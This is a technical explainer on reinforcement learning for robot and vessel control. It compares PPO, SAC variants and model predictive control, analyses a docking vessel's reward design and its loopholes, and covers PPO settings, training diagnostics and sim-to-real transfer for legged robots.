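Plain SAC does badly with thousands of simulated robots. Sabatini and colleagues found two causes besides the action range. The first is that simulators end an episode after a fixed number of steps, and a critic that treats this time limit as a failure learns to undervalue good states. PPO can correct this immediately with the critic's current estimate of the last state's value. SAC keeps each record in a buffer while the critic and policy change, so the software has to store the true last state and recompute its value each time the record is used. The second cause is that one-step targets carry the effect of a fall back to earlier states only slowly, which hurts performance on rough ground. Adding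 up the rewards over several steps before using the critic's estimate speeds this up.

They report that, with these repairs, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots, from four-legged machines to humanoids, a field where PPO is the usual choice. They used one configuration for all seven and kept reward functions that other engineers had designed for PPO, which if anything favours PPO. Their baseline was also unlikely to be weak, because Hutter is a co-author of the PPO library they compared against.

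In December 2025, Seo and colleagues reported that two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, despite rough ground, varied physics and random pushes. Their methods, FastSAC and FastTD3, run thousands of simulated robots in parallel, draw batches of up to about 8,000 records, and take several gradient steps per simulation step. The researchers averaged the two critics because they found that taking the lower one hurt performance. They set each joint's command range from its physical limits, and used fewer than ten reward terms where humanoid walking commonly uses twenty or more. PPO took much longer to train and struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. The team also ran policies on the physical robots.

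They describe at length how they tuned FastSAC and FastTD3, but not how they tuned PPO. Using nearly identical rewards for all three algorithms may not make the comparison fair, because a reward developed alongside one may suit another less well. Sabatini and colleagues criticise the approach for depending on rewards engineered for the task and on many sensitive settings.

FlashSAC, which Kim and colleagues released in April 2026, makes only two gradient updates for every 1,024 new records, but each uses a batch of 2,048 and a network of 2.5 million parameters, about ten times the usual size. Limits on the size of weights, internal signals and gradients keep errors in the critic from building up. Kim and colleagues attribute FlashSAC's advantage to variety, because its buffer of 10 million records mixes the experience of many earlier policies, while PPO trains only on data from its latest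 policy. More passes over each record cannot explain the advantage, since FlashSAC trains on each record about four times on average (2 × 2,048 / 1,024), whereas PPO made ten passes in its 2017 robot tests.

FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, which took PPO about three times as much computing. On 15 tasks with few inputs and commands, such as four-legged walking and gripping, the two performed about equally. On ten tasks with robot hands and humanoids, FlashSAC learned faster and performed better by the end of training. A real G1 walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation with FlashSAC and 3 hours with PPO. Stair climbing took about 4 hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO.

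The simulated comparison looks reasonably fair to PPO, which had settings tuned for each task, while FlashSAC changed only the discount factor. The comparison on the real robot is less clean. Kim and colleagues write in the main text that both methods shared the same reward coefficients, but their appendix lists different ones. The penalty for abrupt changes of command is fifty times larger for FlashSAC, and only PPO has a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early. The appendix explains that each algorithm needs its own weights to work on the real robot, which is plausible, but it means that an unknown part of the difference in hours comes from the rewards rather than the algorithms.

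PPO, however, did best in a comparison in *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid imitated 13 recorded movements, including walking, running and squatting, with five seeds for each. PPO scored about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 of a possible 1,000 steps for all three, so PPO's lead came from following the movements more closely, not from longer episodes.

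All three algorithms used the same settings file, and Al-Hafez and colleagues describe no separate tuning. This is not a fair test, because the algorithms work so differently. SAC and TD3 ran in their plain forms, without the changes that made the fast variants work, and the library keeps both in its experimental part while PPO is the default. The experiment is good evidence that someone who installs this library and changes nothing should use PPO, but it provides little evidence about FastSAC or FlashSAC.

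In the FastSAC, FlashSAC and LocoMuJoCo studies, the best performer was the method the researchers had built or adopted as their default. The task also matters. *RobustRLlib* (2026) reports that off-policy methods scored higher on standard simulated walking and running, while on-policy methods did better in a maze and in car racing from images. A convincing test would give each algorithm the same number of trial settings, choose each one's reward weights by the same procedure, and compare falls and tracking errors instead of reward. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the fast off-policy variants is good on humanoids and robot hands but weak on machines with few inputs and commands. The docking vessel, with nine inputs and five commands, is smaller than any of the 15 tasks on which FlashSAC and PPO performed about equally.

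### Planning with an explicit model

SAC and TD3 produce policies as opaque as PPO's. *Model predictive control* (MPC) works without a trained policy. At every step, the controller uses a model of the machine to predict what a sequence of commands would do, and searches for the best sequence:

minimise the sum of cost(xₖ, uₖ) over the next N steps,
subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and stated limits on x and u

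Here x is the state, u the command and f the model. The controller sends only the first command, measures the result and solves the problem again.

*Autonomous docking using direct optimal control* (2019) treats docking in this way. Its vessel model covers motion in the plane, and spatial limits keep the vessel clear of obstacles. A single optimisation handles manoeuvring, holding position and dividing force among the thrusters. The method ran in real time in simulations of a supply vessel.

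An assessor can check the parts of an MPC controller separately. Its list of limits includes the speed limit, which has no explicit place in the docking network. Engineers can test the model by steering the vessel and comparing its track with the predicted one. If no sequence of commands satisfies the limits, the solver can report this and trigger a fallback, whereas a network returns a command in any situation.

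These checks are still incomplete, because they apply the limits only to the predicted motion. If the model leaves out a current of 0.2 m/s, a prediction 30 seconds ahead is wrong by up to 6 m. Repeating the optimisation at every step corrects much of this error, but a vessel beside a quay may have less than 6 m to spare. The optimisation may also take too long or settle on a poor solution.

*Model Predictive Path Integral Docking of Fully Actuated Surface Vessel* (2025) tested a variant of MPC that samples many possible command sequences. It worked in simulation, but the vessel still had some speed at the berth. The paper lists three obstacles to real use: locating the vessel when satellite positioning is noisy, detecting the dock, and estimating how the vessel moves in wind, waves and currents. A PPO policy also needs position and obstacle measurements, so only the third obstacle is a specific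 disadvantage of MPC.

PPO and MPC both use a model of the vessel, which for PPO is part of the simulator. PPO's advantage is that its model runs only during training, so it can be slow and detailed, and engineers can vary its parameters over thousands of versions. MPC's model must be accurate over the planning horizon and simple enough to solve many times within each control step.

Rough terrain is hard to model accurately because a walking robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips, and the robot may not know the ground ahead. *CTBC* argues that MPC is less robust on legged robots because it depends on accurate, intricate models, though this is a general judgement and not a measured comparison. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites head-to-head studies from racing, adaptive cruise control and power systems, and an engineer can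 look for one close to the machine in question.

The network is also easier to run on board. The docking policy needs the same number of multiplications for every command, about 165,600, which a very modest processor can manage. An MPC solver has to complete an optimisation before each deadline, and the time this takes may vary with the situation.

Engineers can also combine reinforcement learning with MPC. *MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for a Simplified Freight Mission of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2021) uses an MPC scheme as the policy and reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters, for a mission that includes path following and docking. Engineers can still read the limits written into the controller, but the vessel still needs enough on-board computing to run MPC.

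### Choosing a method

| | PPO | SAC, TD3 and their fast variants | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of simulation | Suits cheap, parallel simulation | Suit slow or expensive simulation, and learning on the machine | Needs no training runs, but still needs simulation for testing |
| Quality of the model | Needs a simulator good enough to train in, with its errors varied at random | Same as PPO, with the option of correcting on the machine | Needs a model accurate over the planning horizon and quick to solve |
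| Computing power on board | Little: one pass through a network | Little: one pass through a network | More: an optimisation at every step, finished on time |
| Kind of evidence required | Suits cases where tests, proofs about the network and a run-time guard are enough | Same as PPO, with new evidence after any learning on the machine | Suits cases where reviewers must read the model and limits, backed by tests of the model and solver |

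For the docking vessel, simulation takes little compute and the network is small, so SAC would offer little over PPO. MPC is a stronger alternative. The vessel model in Rørvik's simulator is simple enough for an MPC controller to use directly, so the difficulty of modelling is no reason to choose PPO while the vessel exists only in that simulator. On a real vessel, a PPO policy would justify the extra work of assuring a network only if it docked clearly better than MPC, for instance in gusts and currents that no tractable model captures.

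## Setting up a training run

Once an engineer has chosen PPO for a machine like the docking vessel, most of the remaining decisions are about what the policy receives, what it may command, what earns reward and when an episode ends. PPO's own settings come last. For the docking vessel, Gjærum and colleagues report that the network's size, the reward constants and the PPO settings all came from trial and error.

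### Observations and commands

The observations should include everything the reward depends on, because the critic cannot predict a reward whose cause is missing from its input. The docking vessel's nine inputs meet this requirement. They include the position, heading error, contact and nearest obstacle used in the reward, and the speed of approach, which the reward also uses, can be calculated from position and velocity. The inputs give the berth's position in the vessel's own frame, so a berth 20 m ahead of the bow produces the same numbers whichever way the vessel points. A heading error stored as one number usually jumps from +180 to −180 degrees as the vessel turns past the opposite heading, so the network receives very different inputs for two nearly identical situations. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine removes the jump.

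The inputs also differ in scale. Position can reach 400 m, while a heading error in radians never exceeds 3.14, so at first position dominates the other inputs. The software usually normalises each input by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. This can turn rare events into very large inputs. If the contact flag equals 1 in one record out of a thousand, its standard deviation is about 0.03, and a contact becomes an input of about 32. Many programs therefore cut normalised inputs off at 10. The stored means and deviations are part of the controller, so installing the weights with the wrong ones produces a different, untested controller.

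The network's outputs range from −1 to 1, and the azimuth thrusters' force ranges from −70 to 100 kN. If the software maps one range linearly onto the other, an output of 0 produces 15 kN of forward thrust. An untrained network usually produces outputs near 0, so every early episode would begin with both stern thrusters pushing the vessel forward. Scaling forward and reverse thrust separately maps an output of 0 to zero thrust.

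The published vessel model converts each command into force immediately and does not limit how fast a thruster can swivel, so a policy can learn to swing a thruster through 180 degrees between two steps, which no real azimuth thruster can do. The engineer can prevent this by letting the policy command a limited change of angle instead of the angle itself, and adding the current angle to the observations.

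### The docking vessel's reward

The reward encourages the controller to avoid obstacles and stay at the berth with the right heading. At each step the software adds up the terms below, where d is the distance to the berth in metres, ψ is the heading error and d_obs is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

| Term | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Distance | 2.5 · exp(−d⁴ / (2 · 10²)) if the heading is within 90° of the desired one, otherwise 0 |
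| Heading, only near the berth | 2.5 · exp(−ψ⁴ / (2 · 0.17²)) |
| Obstacle | −2.5 · exp(−d_obs⁴ / (2 · 1²)) |
| Contact | −600, and the episode ends |
| Approach | 1 × the speed at which d shrinks |

Anyone who programs this reward from the paper has to correct it first. The approach term is printed with the wrong sign, so closing on the berth reduces the reward, although the text describes the term as rewarding it. Taken literally, the formula also applies the −600 whenever the heading is more than 90 degrees off. The fourth powers are strange too, since an ordinary bell curve has squares. The distance reward falls to half its maximum 3.4 m from the berth with the fourth power, compared with 11.8 m with a square. These are probably mistakes in the write-up and not in the simulator, but an assessor needs the reward's code to know what the policy learned to do.

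The approach term was a late addition. With the obstacle and contact penalties in place, the policy tended to avoid going near the berth, because the berth lies against the quay, which counts as an obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues describe the approach term as the solution to this problem.

A rough calculation shows why the policy would hold back. A vessel lying perfectly at the berth earns at most 5 per step, ignoring the obstacle term. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 5 per step adds up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. A vessel waiting in open water earns about 0. If an attempt to berth ends in contact with probability p, its value on arrival is

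500 · (1 − p) − 600 · p = 500 − 1,100 · p

which is positive only when p is below 45%. Early in training, a noisy policy probably hits the quay more often than that, so waiting scores better. A policy that waits also gathers no recordings of gentle berthing to learn from.

By a harbour's standards, however, the same penalty is weak. Arriving ten steps later multiplies the 500 by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which costs 48. In the formula above, 48 is also the cost of a 4% chance of contact. The reward therefore treats a 4% risk of hitting the quay as a fair price for docking ten steps sooner. Raising the penalty to 6,000 would lower that price to about 0.7%, but an attempt would then pay only when the risk was below 8%, and the policy would have even more reason to stay away. No single number gives both a bold learner and a careful vessel. (Some training methods avoid this conflict by setting a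 separate limit on expected contacts.)

### Meeting the reward without docking

The approach term rewards progress, and rewards of this kind often have loopholes. As published, it rewards moving towards the berth and does not penalise moving away, as long as the heading is within 90 degrees of the desired one. A vessel could therefore sail in at 1 m/s, back out without penalty and sail in again, earning an average of 0.5 per step without docking. Lying at the berth earns up to ten times as much, so a policy that has found the berth gains nothing from doing this. If an engineer raised the term's constant from 1 to 20 to speed up learning, sailing in and out would earn 10 per step, more than docking does. Gjærum and colleagues do not report such behaviour.

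*ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), which presents a simulator for vessels, uses a safer form of the same idea. At each step, its simulated ferry receives a reward equal to the reduction in distance to the next waypoint, minus 0.1 for the time used. The distance rewards for moving closer and then away again practically cancel, so the time penalty makes the round trip a net loss. However, the time penalty can also make crashing better than idling. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties for idling forever total 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If a collision ended the episode with a penalty below 10, a ferry that had not yet learned to reach its waypoint would do better by ramming a wall.

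Other gaps come from what the reward leaves out. The docking vessel's reward has no term for speed, energy use or thruster wear, and Gjærum and colleagues state that they did not account for the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. PPO therefore does not train the policy to limit these quantities or follow the rules, and a well-trained policy may do worse on both than a poorly trained one.

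The effects of a reward function are hard to predict, so engineers have to test it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Docking Control of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) compared several algorithms on several reward functions and advises testing the reward at every step of its development. With one of these functions, both SAC and TD3 learned to dock a simulated underwater vehicle, even from positions behind the docking station.

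The Trondheim work built up its reward in a similar way, by dividing the task into four:

1. Dynamic positioning: reach a point close by and stay there.
2. Berthing: reach the berth from close by and stay there.
3. Target tracking: start outside the harbour, get near the berth and stay near it.
4. Distance berthing: start far away, up to 400 m from the berth, and dock.

The berthing reward added terms to the dynamic positioning reward, and the final reward combined the berthing and target-tracking rewards. Training on the full task started from the results of the easier subtasks.

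This warm start matters because of the discount factor. In a later test, Gjærum and colleagues found that the trained vessel had reached the berth by step 800 in most episodes. Discounted over 800 steps, the reward of 500 at the berth shrinks to 500 × 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.16, so it can hardly influence the first commands. The distance term is practically zero beyond 50 m. The approach term still gives a signal there, and a policy that can already berth needs to learn only the journey.

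### Ending an episode

Treating a time limit as a failure, one of the errors that held back plain SAC, would also hurt the docking vessel. A vessel lying at the berth when the 2,500 steps run out would have gone on earning reward. Suppose the critic correctly values that state at 500. Handled properly, the last step has

δ = 5 + 0.99 × 500 − 500 = 0

If the software treats the time limit as a real end of the episode, the middle term disappears and δ becomes −495, even though the vessel performed correctly on that step. The advantage formula then spreads this false penalty over roughly the previous twenty steps. The critic cannot learn to predict it because the observations include no clock.

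Ending the episode on success would also be a mistake with this reward. The vessel is rewarded for staying at the berth, so if arrival ended the episode, it would collect more reward by hovering a few metres short. However, letting episodes run on makes the data lopsided. A vessel that arrives at step 800 spends the remaining 1,700 steps, 68% of a full episode, near the berth, where Gjærum and colleagues observed that it repeats the same cycle of states. An engineer can reduce this imbalance by shortening the episodes or starting more of them from difficult positions.

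### PPO settings

Here are the published PPO settings for the docking vessel beside those that Schulman and colleagues used for their simulated robots in 2017.

| Setting | Docking vessel | 2017 robot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| λ for the advantage | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate, policy | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate, critic | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
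| Passes over each batch | at most 8 | 10 |
| Minibatch | 20,000 | 64 |
| Steps gathered per update | not stated | 2,048 |
| "Replay buffer" | 1,000,000 | none |
| Total steps | about 6 million | 1 million |

The list for the docking vessel leaves out the starting standard deviation of the commands, any entropy bonus, the number of random seeds and the rule for stopping before the eighth pass. Anyone repeating the training would have to guess all of these.

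The replay buffer is puzzling, because PPO discards its data after each update. Gjærum and colleagues do not explain the entry and refer readers to Rørvik's thesis for details of the training. They call PPO an on-policy algorithm, so the training probably did not reuse old data. If the million were the number of steps gathered before each update, the policy would have changed only six times during training, which is very few for PPO. The million was most likely the capacity of the program's storage, which the program emptied long before it was full, but only the thesis or its code could confirm this guess.

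The number of steps the program gathered at a time would make a large difference to the training. Six million steps, used at most eight times each in minibatches of 20,000, allow at most 2,400 gradient steps, against some 156,000 in a 2017 robot test. If the program gathered 20,000 steps at a time, it took up to 8 gradient steps on each batch. If it gathered a million, it took up to 400. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate, here 0.0003, at every gradient step. Each weight could therefore move up to 0.0024 on a batch of 20,000 and up to 0.12 on a batch of a million. With the same clipping range and learning rate, the policy could change fifty times as much before the program gathered new data.

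### Details in the code

Programs that implement PPO also contain many steps that the algorithm's description barely mentions. Besides normalising observations, these commonly include the following.

- **Normalising advantages.** The software subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation, so that the size of a step depends less on the scale of the reward. The docking vessel's −600 shows the drawback. Suppose the advantages normally have a standard deviation of 5, and eighty contacts that the critic did not foresee turn up among 20,000 records. The standard deviation rises to nearly 40, and the difference between a good thruster correction (+5) and a bad one (−5) shrinks from 2 to about 0.26.
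- **Scaling rewards.** The critic has to predict returns between about −600 and 500, and an error of 600 has a square of 360,000. Dividing all rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary keeps the critic's gradients manageable.
- **A falling learning rate.** The rate usually drops in a straight line to zero over the run, so that late updates make only fine adjustments.
- **Careful initialisation.** Very small weights in the policy's last layer make its first commands almost the same in every situation, so that early exploration comes from the noise and not from accidents of the starting weights.

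In 2020 two groups measured how much these details matter. Engstrom and colleagues, who traced most of PPO's lead over TRPO to the code, listed nine details and tested four by switching them on and off. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the initialisation were necessary for the best scores, but a clipping rule for the critic was not. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied more than fifty choices and trained over 250,000 policies on five simulated robot tasks. They recommend always normalising observations and making the last layer's initial weights a hundred times smaller, and they count the discount factor among the most important settings to tune for each task. Normalising advantages made little difference, and clipping the critic did harm. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, they found the falling learning rate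 only slightly useful. Both studies used standard benchmarks whose rewards had no rare penalties as large as the docking vessel's, so an engineer with such penalties should test whether normalising advantages does harm.

Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO is unstable because several settings jointly decide how far each update moves the policy, so changing one upsets the balance of the others. The docking vessel's ambiguous buffer is an example, since the number of steps per batch can change the size of an update fiftyfold. Bouftini and Benzaouia propose a rule that compares the old and new policies and stops the update at a single threshold. They also found how the threshold should change with the number of batches collected, which leaves less to tune.

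With this rule, PPO outperformed earlier policy gradient methods on the simulated control tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite. Bouftini and Benzaouia conclude that many of the gains other researchers reported over PPO came largely from comparing new methods with a badly tuned PPO. This gives reason for caution about the better scores that Wang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues reported for their repairs to clipping. The finding is not evidence against SAC or FlashSAC, which are off-policy. Their paper's title also slightly overstates the result, because the version that did so well is PPO with an extra stopping rule. Bouftini and Benzaouia were also testing their own method, as were the researchers they criticise. Whoever is right about the benchmarks, an engineer should limit the size of PPO's updates and tune it with as much effort as the alternative before replacing it.

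### Warning signs during training

A training program can log several numbers that show trouble before the return does. The KL divergence between the old and new policies can be estimated at almost no cost as the average of (r − 1) − log r, where r is the probability ratio. The share of clipped samples is the fraction of records whose ratio has left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The critic's explained variance is

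1 − variance of (target − V) / variance of target

which is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that does no better than a constant, and negative for one that does worse. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per update well above 0.02 | Too many gradient steps per batch, or too high a learning rate | Stop the passes early; lower the learning rate; gather more data per update |
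| More than about a third of samples clipped | Same as above, or exploration noise that has become very small | Same as above; set a minimum standard deviation |
| Almost no samples clipped, and slow learning | Updates too small | Raise the learning rate or add passes |
| Explained variance still near 0, or negative, well into training | Cause of reward missing from the observations; rewards too large; time limit treated as failure | Check the inputs and the end of the episode; scale rewards; train the critic faster |
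| Standard deviation collapses early | Policy has settled on a habit, such as waiting off the quay | Add a small entropy bonus; start more episodes near the goal |
| Standard deviation keeps growing | Entropy bonus too strong; advantages mostly noise; best command at or beyond its limit | Reduce the bonus; gather more data per update; check command ranges |
| Commands stuck at their limits | Range too narrow; outputs saturated; no cost for force or abrupt changes | Check scaling; lower the learning rate; penalise effort or change |
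| Return rises while task success falls | Reward can be met without doing the task | Watch recorded episodes; log each reward term; correct the reward |

Growing noise and commands at their limits often occur together. When the best thrust is the maximum, the software cuts every larger draw back to 100 kN, so widening the bell curve around a mean at the limit doesn't reduce the reward from draws above the mean. The squashing function that limits the network's output is also almost flat near 1. At an output of 0.99, only 2% of the gradient that should bring the command back down gets through.

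The last row of the table is the most important, and tuning PPO will not fix that problem because the algorithm is working correctly. To notice it, the engineer needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward. *ASVSim* defines success as reaching the final goal without a collision and reports it separately from the return. Its ferry, trained with an off-policy method called CrossQ, succeeded in about 60% of 250 episodes in harbours it had not trained in, a figure that an assessor could not have read from a learning curve of the return. Most failures were collisions with obstacles that appeared close to the vessel.

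For the docking vessel, success could mean staying within set limits on distance from the berth, heading and speed for a set time, without contact. The engineer should fix these numbers before training begins. Each change to the reward changes the scale of the return, so the engineer can compare two versions by their success rates but not by their returns.

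## Training in simulation for a real machine

A success rate measured in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers still train controllers in simulation because PPO needs more experience than a physical machine can safely gather. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that learning a stable two-legged walk takes tens of millions of steps, or months of continuous operation. At 50 commands a second, 50 million steps are only about 12 days of motion, but falls, repairs and resets would extend that considerably. They add that the disturbances a robot most needs to practise for are rare in ordinary operation. A simulator can push the robot every ten seconds and reset it after each fall without repairs.

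### A current recipe for a four-legged robot

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, to follow speed commands. They simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot took 24 steps, PPO updated the policy on the pooled 98,304 records, and the cycle ran 20,000 times:

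4,096 × 24 × 20,000 = 1,966,080,000 steps

The policy sends 50 commands a second, so this is 39.3 million seconds of walking, or about 455 days on one robot. Each simulated robot contributed 2 hours and 40 minutes of it. In *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram walking robot, a run with the same number of robots, steps and updates took about eight hours on one graphics card, at roughly 70,000 steps a second, or 1,400 times real time.

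The Go2 policy has 45 inputs: the position and speed of each joint, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the speed command and the previous action. It gets no camera images, so it can sense the ground only through the robot's own movement. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units and 12 outputs, giving it 40,460 parameters, a quarter as many as the docking policy.

This way of training comes from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the physics, the policy and the PPO update on one graphics processor, which removed the slow copying of data between processors. Their policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal trained in under 20 minutes, whereas earlier policies that walked over rough ground with terrain measurements had taken 82 to 120 hours.

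| | Rudin and colleagues | Dao and Fern |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Steps per robot before each update | 24 | 24 |
| Updates | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Total steps | 147 million | 1.966 billion |
| Equivalent time on one robot | 34 days | 455 days |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| γ and λ | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Target KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Terrain heights in the observation | 108 | none |

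Each robot runs for only 24 steps between updates, less than half a second of walking, whereas the 2017 robot tests used 2,048 steps. Rudin and colleagues held the batch size fixed and varied the number of robots from 128 to 16,384. Performance dropped sharply with too many robots because each one contributed too few consecutive steps. The advantage formula explains this, since with these values of γ and λ a surprise 24 steps ahead still has 23% of the weight of an immediate one. With too few robots, performance declined slowly, probably because consecutive records from one robot are nearly alike. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots. A 20-second episode now spans about forty updates, so treating a time limit as a failure became a serious error, and correcting it raised the total reward by 10% to 20%.

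Their program also adjusts the learning rate according to the measured KL divergence, dividing the rate by 1.5 when the divergence exceeds twice the target and multiplying it by 1.5 when the divergence falls below half the target. These choices have barely changed since. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (October 2026) uses the same batch, minibatch, clipping range and KL target. For an engineer with a similar robot, the PPO settings are mostly settled, and most of the remaining work is in the simulator.

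### The reality gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and real environments, in how they move and in what the sensors report. The *performance gap* belongs to one policy:

performance gap = | return in simulation − return on the real machine |

They argue that nobody can eliminate the reality gap, and that nobody needs to because a policy can tolerate the differences that remain. The causes they list include flexing parts that simulators treat as rigid, friction, falling battery voltage, wear, and turbulent flow that simple models cannot capture.

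Worse, a policy can learn to exploit these errors, because PPO raises the return by any means the simulator allows. For example, the policy may learn to turn a ship's thruster through 180 degrees between two time steps, which works only because the simulator is wrong.

The return is a poor measure of the gap in safety between simulation and the real machine. With the docking vessel's reward, one extra collision in every hundred attempts lowers the return by about 11 out of 500. This 2% gap looks like excellent transfer, but a harbour master would object to the extra collisions.

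Sensor errors alone can force engineers to change how they use the machine. In simulation, the policy of Rudin and colleagues climbed 20 cm steps almost every time. The real ANYmal got terrain heights from a map it built with a laser scanner, and errors in the map caused trouble at speed, so the researchers capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. The robot then walked up and down stairs, but the researchers do not report how many attempts succeeded or failed.

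### The controller under the policy

The Go2 policy does not drive the motors directly. It sends a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative controller, which is the cruise-control formula without the integral term, turns the target into torque:

torque = Kp · (target angle − actual angle) − Kd · joint speed

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) used Kp = 20 and Kd = 0.5 for the smaller Unitree Go1. With these gains, a target 0.1 radians beyond the present angle produces 2 newton-metres of torque, or 1 newton-metre less if the joint is already turning towards it at 2 radians per second. A 4 newton-metre load makes a joint sag 0.2 radians below its target, so the policy learns to command an angle beyond the one the joint should reach. Its commands are therefore better understood as requests for torque than as intended poses.

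This layer helps because it reacts quickly. If a foot strikes a stone between two policy commands, a joint controller running at 200 Hz responds within 5 milliseconds, while the policy may take 20. (Dao and Fern give 200 Hz for this controller in their appendix but 1,000 Hz in their main text, which would mean 4 or 20 torque corrections per command.) The engineer can also program the same gains into the simulator and the robot. Some researchers remove the layer. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes a policy that outputs torques itself and took about 16 hours to train in simulation.

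### Fitting the simulator to the machine

System identification means adjusting the simulator's masses, friction and similar parameters until it reproduces the recorded behaviour of the real machine. The usual method sends the same commands to both and compares their paths moment by moment. On a walking robot this comparison soon becomes meaningless, because a tiny difference in the first step puts the real and simulated feet in different places.

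Dao and Fern avoid this by ignoring the order of events. They collect all the readings of one knee angle, for example, from the robot and from the simulator, sort both lists, and average the differences between paired values. If the robot's readings are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 radians and the simulator's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, this average distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. They add these distances for joint positions, joint speeds and commands, and a search program adjusts the simulator to make the total small.

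The search adjusts a small network for each joint, which adds a correction to the simulated torque. Fitting these networks took 64 four-second runs on the robot, just over four minutes in all, and PPO training then continued in the corrected simulator.

In one test the researchers tied a spring to a rear leg and commanded the robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds. It should have covered 4 m, but it stopped 2 m short with the original policy and 18 cm short after the correction. Sideways walking in one direction, which had failed altogether, now worked. In a second test the robot walked on its hind legs without a spring, and its forward drift during sideways walking shrank from 1.2 m to 0.2 m. In one turning test the drift grew from nothing to 25 cm. The researchers measured these distances by hand and list one value per command, so only the large improvements are convincing.

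The failures are more instructive for other machines. In a simulated version of the spring test, adjusting only joint friction and motor inertia made the policy much worse than leaving the simulator alone. No value of friction behaves like a spring, so tuning the parameters did not help when the model had the wrong form. The method also failed on Digit, a humanoid. Because Digit fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards, the recordings contained no backward walking, and the fitted simulator did not reproduce the fall. Engineers need the simulator to be accurate in the conditions where a controller fails, but data from a working controller cover only the conditions where it works.

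### Randomisation, noise and delay

*Domain randomisation* deals with the errors that remain. Instead of one simulator, the engineer trains in many, drawing physical parameters at random for each robot or episode. With θ standing for those parameters, PPO maximises

the average, over random θ, of return(policy, θ)

A policy that cannot sense θ must use one way of moving that is acceptable for every value of θ, so it loses some performance at the most likely values to tolerate the others.

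| | Ground friction | Mass | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.25 | not listed | shoves of up to 1 m/s every 10 s |
| Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | 0.4 to 1.1 | each link × 0.8 to 1.3 | shoves of up to 1 m/s every 10 to 15 s |
| *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* | 0.4 to 1.25 | body −1 to +2 kg | joint gain × 0.9 to 1.1 |

Each parameter range used in simulation is a claim about the conditions the real machine will meet, and an assessor can ask for the measurements that support it. For example, a policy trained only with friction coefficients of 0.4 and above has not been trained on surfaces as slippery as ice.

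To imitate sensor noise, Rudin and colleagues added a random error to almost every observation. They took the error sizes from the real robot, up to 1.5 radians per second for joint speeds and 10 cm for terrain heights. Because the errors are independent at every step, they imitate a jittery sensor but not one that drifts, and a slowly growing position error may be more dangerous.

Bao and colleagues explain that a real motor smooths and delays the torque it is commanded to produce, and that policies trained without this effect tend to be too aggressive. If a command takes 20 milliseconds to act, a policy that observes only the joint's position has no information about a correction already on its way. It may command the correction twice and overshoot, as any feedback loop can. A common remedy is to include the previous action in the observation, as *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) does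 to compensate for actuator lag. *Push the Limit* (2026), on a sprinting humanoid, adds a delayed motor response to the simulator itself. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a network on recordings from the real motors to predict torque, after finding that policies trained without this network transferred badly.

They also judged by eye that the Go1 moved better with the policy running at 100 Hz than at the 50 Hz used in training. At the higher rate, the "previous action" is 10 milliseconds old instead of 20, so the policy works in conditions it never trained in. The robot recovered from three increasingly hard kicks at that rate, which is encouraging, but an assessor should treat the 100 Hz version as a different controller from the one in the simulator.

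### What only the training needs

PPO uses the critic only during training, so the critic's inputs may include quantities that no sensor on the machine can measure. Dao and Fern gave their critic the body's true speed, and in *Around the World* the critic had 22 additional inputs, including disturbances and the robot's mass.

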